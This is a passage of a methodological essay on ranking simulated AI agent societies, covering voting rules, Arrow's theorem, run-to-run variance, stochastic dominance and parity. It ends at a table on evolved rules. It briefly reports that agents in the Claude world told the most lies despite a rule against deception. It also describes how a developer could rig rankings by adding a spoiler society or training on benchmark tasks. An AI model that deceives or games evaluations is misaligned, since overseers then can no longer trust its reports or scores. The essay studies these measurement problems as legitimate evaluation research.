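A world's mean win rate is the share of other worlds it beats, averaged over the outcomes, with a tie counting as half a win. It equals the world's Borda total divided by the maximum of 12, so it gives the same ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a widely used rule for benchmarks.

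Of all possible rankings, *Kemeny's method* picks the one that contradicts the fewest votes. A vote is the order of one pair of worlds on one outcome. The five worlds produce 28 votes, leaving out two ties. The best ranking is Claude, Mixed, Gemini and then the two extinct worlds in either order. It contradicts eight votes. If only nine Claude agents had survived, three different orders of the top three worlds would have tied for the fewest contradicted votes.

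The Borda count and pairwise majority can pick different winners. Suppose that, of four societies, B is best on output and survival but worst on harm, while A is best on harm and second on the other two. Pairwise majority puts B above A, 2–1, but the Borda count puts A first, with 7 points to B's 6. Borda and Condorcet argued about which candidate should win when their methods disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* finds good arguments on both sides.

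Under pairwise majority, two good outcomes can outvote a terrible one, which is a danger for a ranker who worries about harm. The Borda count offers some protection, but it depends on which other societies are in the table. If A is better than the other two societies on every outcome and the ranker removes those two, B wins the Borda count as well as the pairwise majority.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

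In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that problems like these are unavoidable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, no rule for combining rankings of three or more alternatives can meet all of the following conditions. In an evaluation, they would mean:

- **Unrestricted domain:** The rule works whatever order each outcome puts the societies in. A ranker who publishes the rule before the experiment needs this.
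- **Social ordering:** The result is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** A society that is better than another on every outcome ranks above it.
- **Non-dictatorship:** No single outcome decides every pair on which it isn't tied.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** The order of two societies depends only on how each outcome orders those two. A third society's results make no difference.

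Each method violates at least one condition. Pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking, while the Borda count and Kemeny's method violate independence. A strict priority order, such as deaths first and then output, meets every condition except non-dictatorship. That may be acceptable in an evaluation, because outcomes don't have a claim to an equal say as voters do, and a ranker may want human deaths to override every other outcome.

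If we give up only the requirement for a ranking, a rule that meets the other conditions can produce a cycle that includes every alternative, as Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that ignore how far apart societies score on each outcome. Arrow left out the strength of people's preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare one person's with another's. Outcomes also lack a common unit, but the gaps between societies on each outcome can be measured. A weighted sum with fixed goalposts uses those gaps. It can avoid cycles and keep other societies from affecting how two societies rank against each other, but the ranker has to choose the exchange rates between outcomes.

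According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen concluded from the theorem that good social choices need more information than rankings provide. Using rankings alone is easier to defend in an election than in an evaluation of societies, including societies of AI agents.

One compromise is to use grades. The ranker decides in advance what counts as good, fair or poor on each outcome, then ranks the societies by their middle grade. With an odd number of outcomes, this method meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. But serious harm may not lower a society's middle grade. If "good" means at least eight survivors, at most ten crimes and at least 200 posts, the Gemini world is good on survivors and posts, so its middle grade is good, the same as Claude's, despite its 683 crimes.

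### Cycles and flips on a real benchmark

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often these problems occur in the results of 23 older language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The voters were metrics such as accuracy, running time and length of output.

In formal logic, a version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had the shortest output, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. If each outcome gets one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each by two votes to one.

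Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every set of three metrics from a list of six, and with 22 models there can be about 30,000 combinations of three models and three metrics in each subject. The result therefore doesn't mean that a typical ranking has a 90% chance of a cycle.

A second test gives a better idea of the risk. It covered 3,486 combinations of three to nine models and three to six metrics, each on all 57 subjects. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure fell to 81% with one accuracy and two efficiency metrics, and to 58% with nine models and four metrics.

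Gordienko and colleagues tested how adding a model affects the ranking of the others. In each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, which is equivalent to a Borda count. Adding one more model changed the order of at least one pair of the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects.

In world history, for example, adding Llama-2, the least accurate model, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude 3 Opus dropped one place in the ranking by time while GPT-3.5 kept its place.

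The order of the Mixed and Gemini worlds is just as fragile. Suppose a sixth world joins them with five survivors, 200 crimes and 50 posts. It ranks above both on crimes and below both on posts, but on survivors it ranks below Gemini and above Mixed. Gemini therefore gains one more point than Mixed and overtakes it, 8.5 to 8.

A developer could exploit this by entering an extra society chosen to push a rival down. One defence is to calculate every society's win rate only against a fixed set of reference societies. Later entrants then can't change anyone else's score.

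### Patterns that prevent cycles

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for any combination of rankings. If the rankings follow certain patterns, pairwise majority can meet the other four conditions. Gordienko and colleagues tested three of these patterns.

Rankings are *single-peaked* if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it hot, Mama likes it cold, and Baby likes it warm but prefers hot to cold. Each bear has a different favourite, but majority voting still gives a consistent order of warm, then hot, then cold. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that single-peaked rankings always produce a consistent majority order when the number of voters is odd. With three options, rankings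 are single-peaked if at least one option is never anyone's last choice.

Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of models splits into two groups so that each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. This can happen when some models are both less accurate and slower than the rest. Group-separability also guarantees a consistent ranking when an odd number of metrics vote. In the third pattern, near-consensus, no two metrics order more than one pair of models differently.

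The table shows how many of the 3,486 combinations followed each pattern in all 57 subjects.

| Metrics used | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Near-consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 99% | 88% | 79% |
| At least one efficiency metric | 33% | 27% | 4% |
| All combinations | 41% | 35% | 13% |

The high figures for accuracy are unsurprising because the four accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one. With two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric, pairwise majority was consistent 99.9% of the time. But the two accuracy metrics are nearly identical and can together decide almost every pair, so the result is close to a ranking by accuracy alone.

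### Would output and harm follow a pattern?

Output and harm often conflict, so they resemble accuracy and speed more than four measures of accuracy. Gordienko and colleagues also ranked seven machine-learning methods on 80 OpenML datasets, with accuracy, training time and running time as the voters. None of the 80 sets of rankings was single-peaked, and only four were group-separable.

Claude, Gemini and Mixed fail the quick test for single-peaked rankings because each comes last among the three on a different outcome. Mixed is last on survivors, Gemini on crimes and Claude on posts.

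The pattern is more plausible for several versions of one system that differ mainly in how cautious the agents are. The most cautious version might have the fewest crimes, the boldest might have the highest output, and a version in between might have the most survivors. If the rankings were single-peaked when the versions are ordered by caution, pairwise majority would choose the version with the most survivors. But nobody has shown that agent societies behave this way.

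The guarantee for single-peaked rankings also requires an odd number of outcomes. Adding verified deceptions as a fourth voter, alongside survivors, crimes and posts, leaves six of the ten pairs of worlds tied. With only one measure of output and one of harm, pairwise majority can't rank two societies when each is ahead on one measure.

Votes can still be useful when no pattern holds. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking on 40 of the 80 OpenML datasets, and one method beat all the others on another 21. When there is no such winner, Gordienko and colleagues recommend finding the smallest group in which every member beats every option outside it, then choosing from that group according to the application's priorities. In *Emergence World*, that group is Claude, Mixed and Gemini, and an operator who cares most about crime would choose Claude.

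### What voting hides

Giving each outcome one vote weights the outcomes equally, even though voting appears to use no weights. The Borda count adds up the points each society earns for its rank on each outcome, with equal weight for every outcome.

Giving an important metric extra votes by repeating its ranking, as Gordienko and colleagues suggest, often changes nothing when there are three outcomes and pairwise majority decides. Unless two societies tie on an outcome, weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 give the same results as equal weights, because any two outcomes still outvote the third. An outcome with more than half the votes decides the order of every pair of societies that don't tie on it.

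Splitting an outcome in two can also double its influence. Akkil and colleagues report that the Mixed world posted 211 blog articles and 149 billboard notes, while Claude's posted 193 and 56. If the ranker counts articles and notes separately, Mixed gets two votes for its writing, and Claude's 2–1 win becomes a 2–2 tie. The same split helps Claude against Gemini, whose 281 posts were about half articles and half notes. Claude wrote more articles than Gemini, so it gains a vote and their tie becomes a 2–1 win for Claude.

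Most seriously, voting ignores the size of the gaps between societies. A society with one more death than its rival loses the vote on survival, just as it would with a hundred more. The Mixed world could have had anywhere from one to nine survivors without changing any vote, yet one more death in the Claude world would have created a cycle.

Tiny differences can also decide a vote. When Gordienko and colleagues tested rankings based on accuracy, time and length, changing running times by at most 5% altered about 19% of the rankings that had been consistent.

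The mean win rate is, however, harder to rig than an average of the scores. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it first. For a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate, 13 under a plain average of scores, and 12 under pairwise majority. A ranking of agent societies with only three outcomes would be easier to rig under pairwise majority, because a society that is best on two of them beats every other, however badly it does on the third.

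## Allowing for chance, few runs and rare disasters

Weighted sums, harm limits, dominance and voting all start from a table with one number per outcome for each society. But language models generate text partly at random, and one early difference can change how a society develops. Each society therefore has a range of possible results, and each run is a single draw from that range.

### How much results change from run to run

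In the gridworld of Kumar and colleagues, the HHH rules scored from 0.15 to 0.35 over ten runs, and the LLM-generated rules scored from 0.28 to 0.38. The LLM-generated rules did better on average, but an experimenter who ran each set once could have seen the HHH rules score higher. The evolved rules varied much less, from 0.550 to 0.570.

Reusing the same random seeds doesn't remove the variation between runs. Niranjani and colleagues ran the standard public goods game twice with the same ten seeds. Without a constitution, one seed scored 0.334 the first time and 0.423 the second. Among the groups that wrote their own rules, the seeds that did well the first time did no better than the others the second time. The averages over ten runs hardly moved, from 0.336 to 0.332 without a constitution and from 0.376 to 0.380 with self-written rules.

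One run of each society is enough to rank them when the gap between them is large compared with the spread within each. In the 80-turn gridworld, every run under the evolved constitution beat every run of the other two groups, so one run of each would have put it first. The other two groups' scores overlap. Agents who wrote their own constitution averaged 0.319 and agents without one averaged 0.257, but in a random pairing of one run from each group, the group without a constitution wins 31% of the time.

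*Emergence World* publishes only one run per world. The contrast between ten survivors and none is probably solid, since the overall pattern held across the other runs. But we can't tell whether the difference between the Mixed world's 360 posts and Gemini's 281 is more than chance, because the paper doesn't report how much the number of posts varied. A representative run is also unlikely to include a rare disaster.

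Most of the text-generation papers surveyed in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) did not use statistical inference, and the share using it fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024.

Choosing a winner from noisy scores biases the winner's score upward, because the highest score is likely to be partly luck. Kumar and colleagues' search ran about 180 simulations, two per candidate constitution, which allows for about 90 candidates. The winner scored 0.577 in the search and 0.556 over ten runs, but those ten include the two that got it selected, so the other eight must have averaged about 0.551. (The published maximum of 0.570 can't be right if two of the ten runs averaged 0.577.) The bias is trivial compared with the lead over HHH, but it could decide a close contest, so a ranker should score the winner on new runs only.

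### What ten quiet runs rule out

Suppose a society goes through ten runs without a disaster. If the true probability of disaster per run is p, the chance of ten clean runs is (1 − p)^10. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

After ten runs without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For larger numbers of disaster-free runs, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

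| Runs without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

One disaster in ten runs, rather than none, raises the upper bound on the disaster rate only from 26% to 39%. A table showing no collapses for one society and one collapse for another is therefore weak evidence about which is safer. A ranker who sets a harm limit such as "at most a 1% chance of losing six or more agents" needs 299 runs without such a loss to show that a society meets it.

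The bound also assumes that future runs have the same conditions as past ones. Under the standard rules of the public goods game, the evolved constitution scored between 0.460 and 0.475 in all ten runs, well above the alternatives. When Niranjani and colleagues changed the multiplier so that contributing to the pool destroyed value, the evolved constitution came last. Its consistent earlier scores were no evidence against this risk, because all ten runs used the same multiplier.

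### When an average hides a disaster

Here are invented results for three societies, each run ten times. They show the percentage of work completed in each run, from worst to best. In society B's worst run, every agent died on the first day.

| Society | Ten runs, sorted | Mean | Worst run | Mean of worst three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58, 58, 60, 60, 62, 62, 64, 64, 66, 66 | 62.0 | 58 | 58.7 |
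| B | 0, 76, 78, 78, 80, 80, 80, 82, 82, 84 | 72.0 | 0 | 51.3 |
| C | 50, 66, 68, 68, 70, 70, 70, 70, 72, 72 | 67.6 | 50 | 61.3 |

Each measure ranks a different society first. B has the highest mean, because nine excellent runs outweigh one extinction. A has the best worst run, and C has the best average over its three worst runs. In finance, the average of the worst few percent of outcomes is called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk.

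Averaging more of the worst runs moves the score from the worst case towards the mean. A leads on the worst run alone and ties with C on the worst two. C leads on the worst three, four or five, ties with B on the worst six, and falls behind B when more runs are included. The ranker should choose how many runs to average before seeing the results, as with any weight.

The worst run tends to get worse as an experimenter does more runs, so ranking by it penalises the society tested most. All three measures can also miss a risk of disaster if no disaster occurs during the runs. If B's true risk of extinction is 10% per run, ten runs will show no extinction 35% of the time. When that happens, B would average about 80 and probably beat A and C on every measure in the table.

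The Stability Score cannot fall below zero, so a bad run and a catastrophic one count the same. The floor also hides how much results vary. All ten runs under the Zero-Sum rules scored exactly 0, so the paper reports a standard deviation of 0.00 for them.

The floor can even favor a volatile society over a steady one. Suppose that, without the floor, one society scores 0.40 in one run and −0.20 in another, while a second society scores 0.15 in both. The steady society has the higher average, 0.15 to 0.10. With the floor, the volatile one wins, 0.20 to 0.15, because its −0.20 counts as zero. Kumar and colleagues' formula applies the floor to each run, but the code in their appendix averages the runs and has no floor.

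### Stochastic dominance for one outcome

Sometimes a ranker can compare two sets of runs without choosing between the mean and the worst case. Society A has *first-order stochastic dominance* over society B if, for every level of the outcome, A is at least as likely as B to reach that level, and more likely for some levels. With equal numbers of runs, the check is simple. Sort each society's results and compare worst with worst, second worst with second worst, and so on up to the best. These are the sorted scores from the gridworld of Niranjani and colleagues:

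| Rank of run | No constitution | Self-written | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 0.037 | 0.115 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.243 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.220 | 0.272 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.323 | 0.450 |
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.327 | 0.450 |
| 6 | 0.283 | 0.340 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 0.288 | 0.367 | 0.458 |
| 8 | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.467 |
| 9 | 0.338 | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| 10 (best) | 0.417 | 0.433 | 0.500 |

The evolved constitution scores highest in every row, and self-written rules score higher than no rules in every row. A society that scores higher than another in every row dominates it, and anyone who prefers higher scores should prefer the dominant society, however much they fear a bad run. None of the invented societies dominates another, because B has the lowest worst run, and A has the highest worst run but the lowest results everywhere else.

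Dominance in ten runs doesn't prove dominance in general, and a lead in all ten rows is less convincing than it looks. If two societies were identical, one of them would still lead in every row of such a table with probability 2/11, or 18%. Niranjani and colleagues' test of the average scores happens to give the same figure, p = 0.182, for self-written rules against none.

One exceptional run can also prevent dominance. On productivity alone, self-written rules lead at every rank except the top one, where the best run completed 87.3% of the projects without a constitution and 86.7% with self-written rules. A weaker test, *second-order* dominance, settles cases like this for anyone who dislikes risk. An option passes if the average of its worst run, its worst two, its worst three and so on is always at least as high as the other option's, and self-written rules pass easily.

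### Several outcomes at once

Checking each outcome separately can miss how outcomes combine within a run. For example, two societies might each have high output in half their runs and many crimes in half. In the first society, the high-output runs are the ones with few crimes, while in the second they are the ones with many. The separate lists of output and crime are identical for both societies, but only the first has any runs with high output and few crimes, which makes a large difference to an operator who needs at least one.

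With several outcomes, we therefore compare whole runs. A dominates B if we can pair each run of A with a different run of B so that A's run is at least as good on every outcome.

In the gridworld, the evolved constitution does at least as well as the alternatives on both productivity and conflict, however the runs are paired. Its least productive run completed 87.7% of the projects, more than any run of the other groups, and it had no attacks or thefts. Self-written rules fall just short of dominating no rules. Nine of the ten runs without rules can be paired with runs that had self-written rules and did at least as well on both measures. The tenth completed 87.3% of the projects, which no run with self-written rules matched.

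### Using the size of some gaps

First-order dominance uses only the order of results, which leaves many pairs incomparable. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that also uses the size of the gap between results where that size is meaningful. The method was developed to compare machine-learning programs across many data sets, but runs of a society can take the place of data sets.

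The ranker first divides the outcomes into two kinds. On a metric outcome, such as credits earned, the size of a gap matters as well as its direction. On an ordinal outcome, such as a rating from 1 to 5, only the order matters. The method then considers every way of assigning a value to a result that meets two conditions:

- A result that is at least as good on every outcome gets at least as high a value.
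- If one improvement is at least as large as another on every metric outcome, it adds at least as much value.

A dominates B in this generalized sense if A's average value over its runs is at least as high as B's under every permitted assignment. The ranker never has to say how many crimes equal a death, and adding a third society can't change how the first two compare.

A computer can check this with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best or worst case under a list of linear conditions. The program finds the permitted values least favourable to A. If A's average still isn't below B's, A dominates. To test whether the result could be chance, the computer pools the runs of both societies, randomly reassigns them to the two societies many times, and counts how often the shuffled data are at least as favourable to A as the real data. Jansen and colleagues also let the ranker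 set a minimum difference in value, which orders more pairs and can make the test considerably more sensitive.

Treating an outcome as metric means assuming that equal gaps count equally along the whole scale. If the work completed by societies A, B and C is the only outcome and is treated as metric, its values must follow a straight line, and the method compares means. B then comes first despite its extinction. If work is treated as ordinal, all three remain incomparable. A ranker who thinks the death of a society's last agent is worse than the death of its first should treat survivors as ordinal, because a metric scale would count the two deaths equally.

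### The GSD-front

Generalized dominance often leaves several societies unranked, so it produces a shortlist. This shortlist, called the *GSD-front*, is the set of candidates that no other candidate strictly dominates. In the 80-turn gridworld, it contains only the evolved constitution. Among A, B and C, it contains all three if work is ordinal.

Garces Arias and colleagues used it to ask whether human writing still has any advantage over a language model's. They took 50 openings from Wikipedia and Wikinews texts, each with its original human continuation, and had the model Qwen 2.5 7B write five more continuations, each with a different decoding strategy (a procedure for picking the next word from the model's probabilities). Every text got one metric score from a formula and two ordinal ratings from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers gave the ratings without knowing where each text came from.

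The test starts from the assumption that human text is not in the front and rejects it only if five separate comparisons, one with each strategy, are all significant. All five were significant at the 5% level, so the conclusion is that none of the strategies makes human text redundant. This doesn't show that human text is better than any of them, and the strategies may also be in the front.

The result is also fragile. Garces Arias and colleagues calculated that it would remain significant only if no more than one of the 50 openings came from some other, arbitrary source. And although the method avoids weights, the data already contain some, because the metric score is a composite index, a harmonic mean of coherence, diversity and predictability.

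### Measuring near misses

A yes-or-no test treats a tiny violation of dominance like a large one. In the version of the public goods game where contributing destroys value, groups without a constitution beat groups under the evolved constitution at nine of ten ranks. The exception was the lowest rank, where the worst run without a constitution scored 0.469 and the worst run under the evolved one scored 0.475. *Almost* stochastic dominance measures such exceptions with a violation ratio. For one outcome, we square the gap at each rank and find the share of the total that comes from ranks where the supposed winner is behind. Here the ratio is 0.2%, so the groups without a constitution almost dominate.

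Squaring makes the ratio sensitive to disasters. The invented society B also beats A at nine of ten ranks, but its one extinction produces a violation ratio of 55%. If only one run in 100 ended in extinction and the other runs stayed the same, the ratio would drop to about 10%, so B could still pass a generous threshold despite the rare catastrophe.

For several outcomes, *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) pairs runs so that the total shortfall is as small as possible, using optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that finds such pairings. This normally takes enormous samples when there are many outcomes, because the error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d) for n samples and d outcomes. With nine outcomes, halving the error could take 512 times as many samples. The paper adds a term that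 smooths the pairing, after which four times as many are enough.

One test of the method compared 12 language models on nine automatic measures of text quality, using between 100 and 5,000 answers per model. The method's ranking agreed more closely with ChatGPT's judgements of the same answers than did the rankings from two other methods, which first merged the nine measures into one.

The choices of scale and ranking rule from earlier stages matter here too. The method adds up the shortfalls on different outcomes, so each outcome's scale acts as a weight whenever dominance isn't perfect. Rioux and colleagues turned 132 pairwise tests into a single list with a Borda count, in which adding a model can reorder the others.

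### How many runs, and at what cost

The number of runs limits how low the p-value from the shuffling test can be. With three runs from each of two societies, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three, so the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 20, even if every run of one society beats every run of the other. Comparing all five worlds of *Emergence World* in both directions takes 20 tests, and keeping the overall risk of a false finding at 5% then requires at least six runs per world.

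Those minimums apply when the societies' results don't overlap at all. In the gridworld, if the gap between societies with self-written rules and those with no rules is real, an 80% chance of confirming a gap like it would take about 40 runs of each. The next table compares a game from Niranjani and colleagues, where one run takes 1.5 to 2.5 hours, with a world that runs for 15 days of real time.

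| Purpose | Runs per society | Game | 15-day world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate two societies that never overlap | 3 | 5–8 hours | 45 days |
| The same for all pairs of five | 6 | 9–15 hours | 90 days |
| Confirm a moderate gap | 40 | 60–100 hours | 1.6 years |
| Show that disaster risk is below 5% | 59 | 90–150 hours | 2.4 years |
| Show that disaster risk is below 1% | 299 | 450–750 hours | 12 years |

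Experimenters can run many copies at once, which saves time but not money. Kumar and colleagues paid roughly $50 to $100 for about 180 gridworld simulations, so 299 would cost less than $200. Each run of a 15-day world would cost much more, because the five published ones average about 14,000 logged actions, while a 40-turn gridworld run has at most 180 agent turns.

Shorter runs would help if early results predicted later ones. Akkil and colleagues report that the worlds had clearly separated within a week and that their final outcomes were essentially settled by then. The Mixed world gives reason to doubt this, because seven of its agents died around 8 April, probably the eleventh day, so a one-week run would probably have ended with ten survivors. Akkil and colleagues also describe societies that hold together and then collapse suddenly, which is the pattern a short run is most likely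 to miss.

Staging the danger is more promising. The *Emergence World* platform can simulate a rogue agent, a phishing attack or a sudden shortage. Suppose an operator knows that 2% of deployments face a serious phishing attack, and a society collapses in three of ten runs with a staged one. The 95% upper bound on the chance of collapse under attack is 61%. Multiplying this by 2% gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on the share of deployments that collapse because of such an attack. Without staging, the operator would need about 250 runs in a row without a collapse to support the same bound. The staged bound depends on knowing how common the attacks are, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to stage.

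## Giving a verdict and checking what it encourages

Most readers will see only a sentence or two of the result, however carefully the ranker compared the societies. Akkil and colleagues tried to avoid a verdict by giving *Emergence World* no overall score, but journalists ranked the worlds anyway.

### Verdicts on an unranked scorecard

Angelo's headline in Fortune was that Claude was the safest. The article supports this with Claude's zero crimes, ten survivors and high voter turnout. The announcement Angelo drew on gave no count of lies, so the article mentions the rule against deception but not how often agents broke it. "Safest" therefore means the fewest crimes and deaths, and doesn't account for honesty, on which the Claude world came last.

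Euronews (2026) reported that Claude had the strongest outcome, for similar reasons: strong governance, no crime and no deaths. The article lists blog posts among the measures, but its verdict isn't based on them, and agents in the Mixed world wrote more posts than Claude's, 211 to 193. The strong governance includes the 98% approval rate that Akkil and colleagues describe in the announcement as a rubber stamp.

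The strangest verdict is on a monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its AI-generated summary, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation*, says that Claude and Gemini both "maintained order". That is true only if order means that the agents were still alive. The Gemini world had 683 crimes, more than any other, and its crime rate per agent-day was about the same as that of the Grok world, which supposedly collapsed. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* gives the 683 crimes and reports that only Claude kept both order and its whole population. The OECD monitor also lists "Physical (death)" as a harm in this case, apparently because simulated agents ran out of energy. It carries a disclaimer that its entries are not the OECD's official views.

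Refusing to rank left other people to choose which outcomes mattered, and they didn't say which ones they had chosen. A ranker can prevent some of this by naming the outcomes in the verdict. "No crimes, no deaths, most lies" is still short, and unlike with "the safest", a reader can tell from it what the Claude world did well and badly.

### When neither society seems better

Suppose an operator has to choose between the Gemini and Mixed worlds. Gemini had seven more survivors, while Mixed had 331 fewer crimes and 79 more posts. After thinking about it at length, the operator can't say either is better.

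The small-improvement argument suggests that the Gemini and Mixed worlds are not equal. If they were, a Gemini world with 682 crimes instead of 683 would be better than Mixed, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. Yet most people who found the original choice hard would find the new one just as hard. Rabinowicz explains the argument with two artists and a third who is very similar to one of them but slightly better.

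In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argues that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth possibility being on a par. Suppose a world has three survivors, 700 crimes and no posts. Gemini is clearly better than this world. Suppose we then improve the world by removing one crime or adding one post at a time until it matches Mixed. Chang claims that such a small step can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Gemini and Mixed must be comparable too.

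The reasoning resembles an old puzzle about heaps, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing all of them does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument depends on "comparable" being vague in the way "heap" is.

If Chang is right, an operator can reasonably choose either world, but shouldn't let a trivial advantage settle the choice. A 1% discount on running costs would decide between two equally good societies, but it needn't decide between two that are on a par, just as a slightly higher salary needn't decide between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. A ranker also can't show parity by giving each society a range of scores and looking for overlap, because parity in Chang's sense doesn't fit any such range, according to her later paper *Parity, interval value, and choice*.

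John Broome, another philosopher, thinks the comparison is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and losing one more hair doesn't settle whether they are bald. Likewise, one fewer crime doesn't settle whether Gemini is better than Mixed. Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the related objection that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness.

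Broome also argues that vagueness rules out true incomparability. A range of incomparable societies would presumably have vague boundaries. Near one boundary, it would be false that Mixed is better than Gemini, but not quite false that Gemini is better than Mixed. Broome thinks this difference is enough to make Gemini better, so the two would not be incomparable. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* disputes the argument and sets out a model of value that allows both vagueness and incomparability.

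On Broome's view, the operator can make the word "better" more precise for the purpose at hand, as a legislature does with "adult" when it sets the age of adulthood at 18. For example, an operator might give survivors at least 40% of the weight and split the rest equally between crimes and posts. Gemini is then better on the min-max scales used earlier. The operator should make this decision public, because someone else could reasonably have chosen a different minimum.

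### The best option and one that nothing beats

An operator doesn't have to settle that dispute before choosing. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes a *best* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which no other option beats. His example is a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't rank them. Neither haystack is best, but both are maximal, and either is better than starving.

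If only survivors, crimes and posts count and the operator has no view on their weights, no world is best. Claude, Gemini and Mixed are all maximal, and the operator can defend choosing any of them. Claude beats Grok and GPT-5-mini, which rules them out. If the operator also accepts that survivors matter at least as much as crimes, and crimes at least as much as posts, Claude is best.

Sen also distinguishes rankings that are incomplete for now from rankings that can't be completed. More runs could help if the operator is unsure about Gemini and Mixed because there is only one run of each, but they won't help the operator decide how to weigh seven agents against 331 crimes.

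Parity also affects how a ranker should define dominance. The definition used so far requires a society to be at least as good on every outcome. Some writers say "not worse" instead, which sounds the same, but the philosopher Brian Hedden shows that it leads to cycles. Suppose someone considers 40 thefts to be on a par with nine arsons and also with ten, and treats each week's harm as a separate outcome:

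| Society | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 arsons | 40 thefts | 10 arsons |
| B | 10 arsons | 9 arsons | 40 thefts |
| C | 40 thefts | 10 arsons | 9 arsons |

A is better than B in week 1 and no worse in the other two weeks, so A ranks above B under the looser definition. By the same reasoning, B ranks above C and C ranks above A, although all three societies had 19 arsons and 40 thefts in total. Under the stricter definition, none of them dominates another.

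### Does the choice reveal a weight?

An economist might object that this discussion is irrelevant because the operator will deploy something anyway, and the choice will show what the operator was willing to give up. On this view, refusing to state a weight only hides the weight that the choice implies.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example from tau2-bench, a test of customer service agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate of four systems, but o4-mini overtook it once each dollar of cost per task counted for more than 5.14 percentage points of success. That threshold values a completed task at about $19.50 (1 / 0.0514), so anyone who picks Claude from those four is acting as if a completed task is worth more than that.

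The objection is correct that choices imply weights, and an operator should work them out. But a single choice only limits what those weights could be. Choosing Claude over the Mixed world is consistent with any weight on posts up to about 66%, if survivors and crimes share the rest equally. It is also consistent with having no fixed weights, since an operator who thinks the two worlds are on a par still has to deploy one of them.

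The objection is stronger when the operator chooses repeatedly. Suppose an operator who can't rank Gemini and Mixed replaces Gemini with Mixed, and later replaces Mixed with a version of Gemini that has 700 crimes. Each change looked acceptable, but the operator ends up with a system worse than the original. To prevent this, the operator should keep a record of the systems already given up and never adopt anything worse than one of them. Switching between systems that are hard to rank is still allowed.

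### When a score becomes a target

A published score also affects what developers build. Niranjani and colleagues tested this in the public goods game. They took rules that a search had tuned to the Stability Score, kept them fixed, and changed the game.

In the original game, the pool multiplies contributions by 1.5. If all six players put in their ten tokens, each gets back 15. A player who keeps everything while the others contribute ends up with 22.5, and the contributors get 12.5. Everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each player gains more by keeping their tokens.

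The search ran for 30 rounds. The model writing the rules had a description of this game, the multiplier, the formula for the score and an instruction to maximise that score. It produced three rules: contribute ten tokens every round, spend one token to punish a player who contributed less, and announce that you will contribute fully. Other groups started with no rules and voted on their own rules. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose two changes, which were decided by simple majority.

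Niranjani and colleagues then lowered the multiplier without changing the evolved rules. At 0.75, full contribution turns each player's ten tokens into 7.5, so the group does best if nobody contributes. The agents who voted could see the new multiplier. Each score is an average over ten runs:

| Multiplier | No rules | Rules the agents voted on | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
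| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

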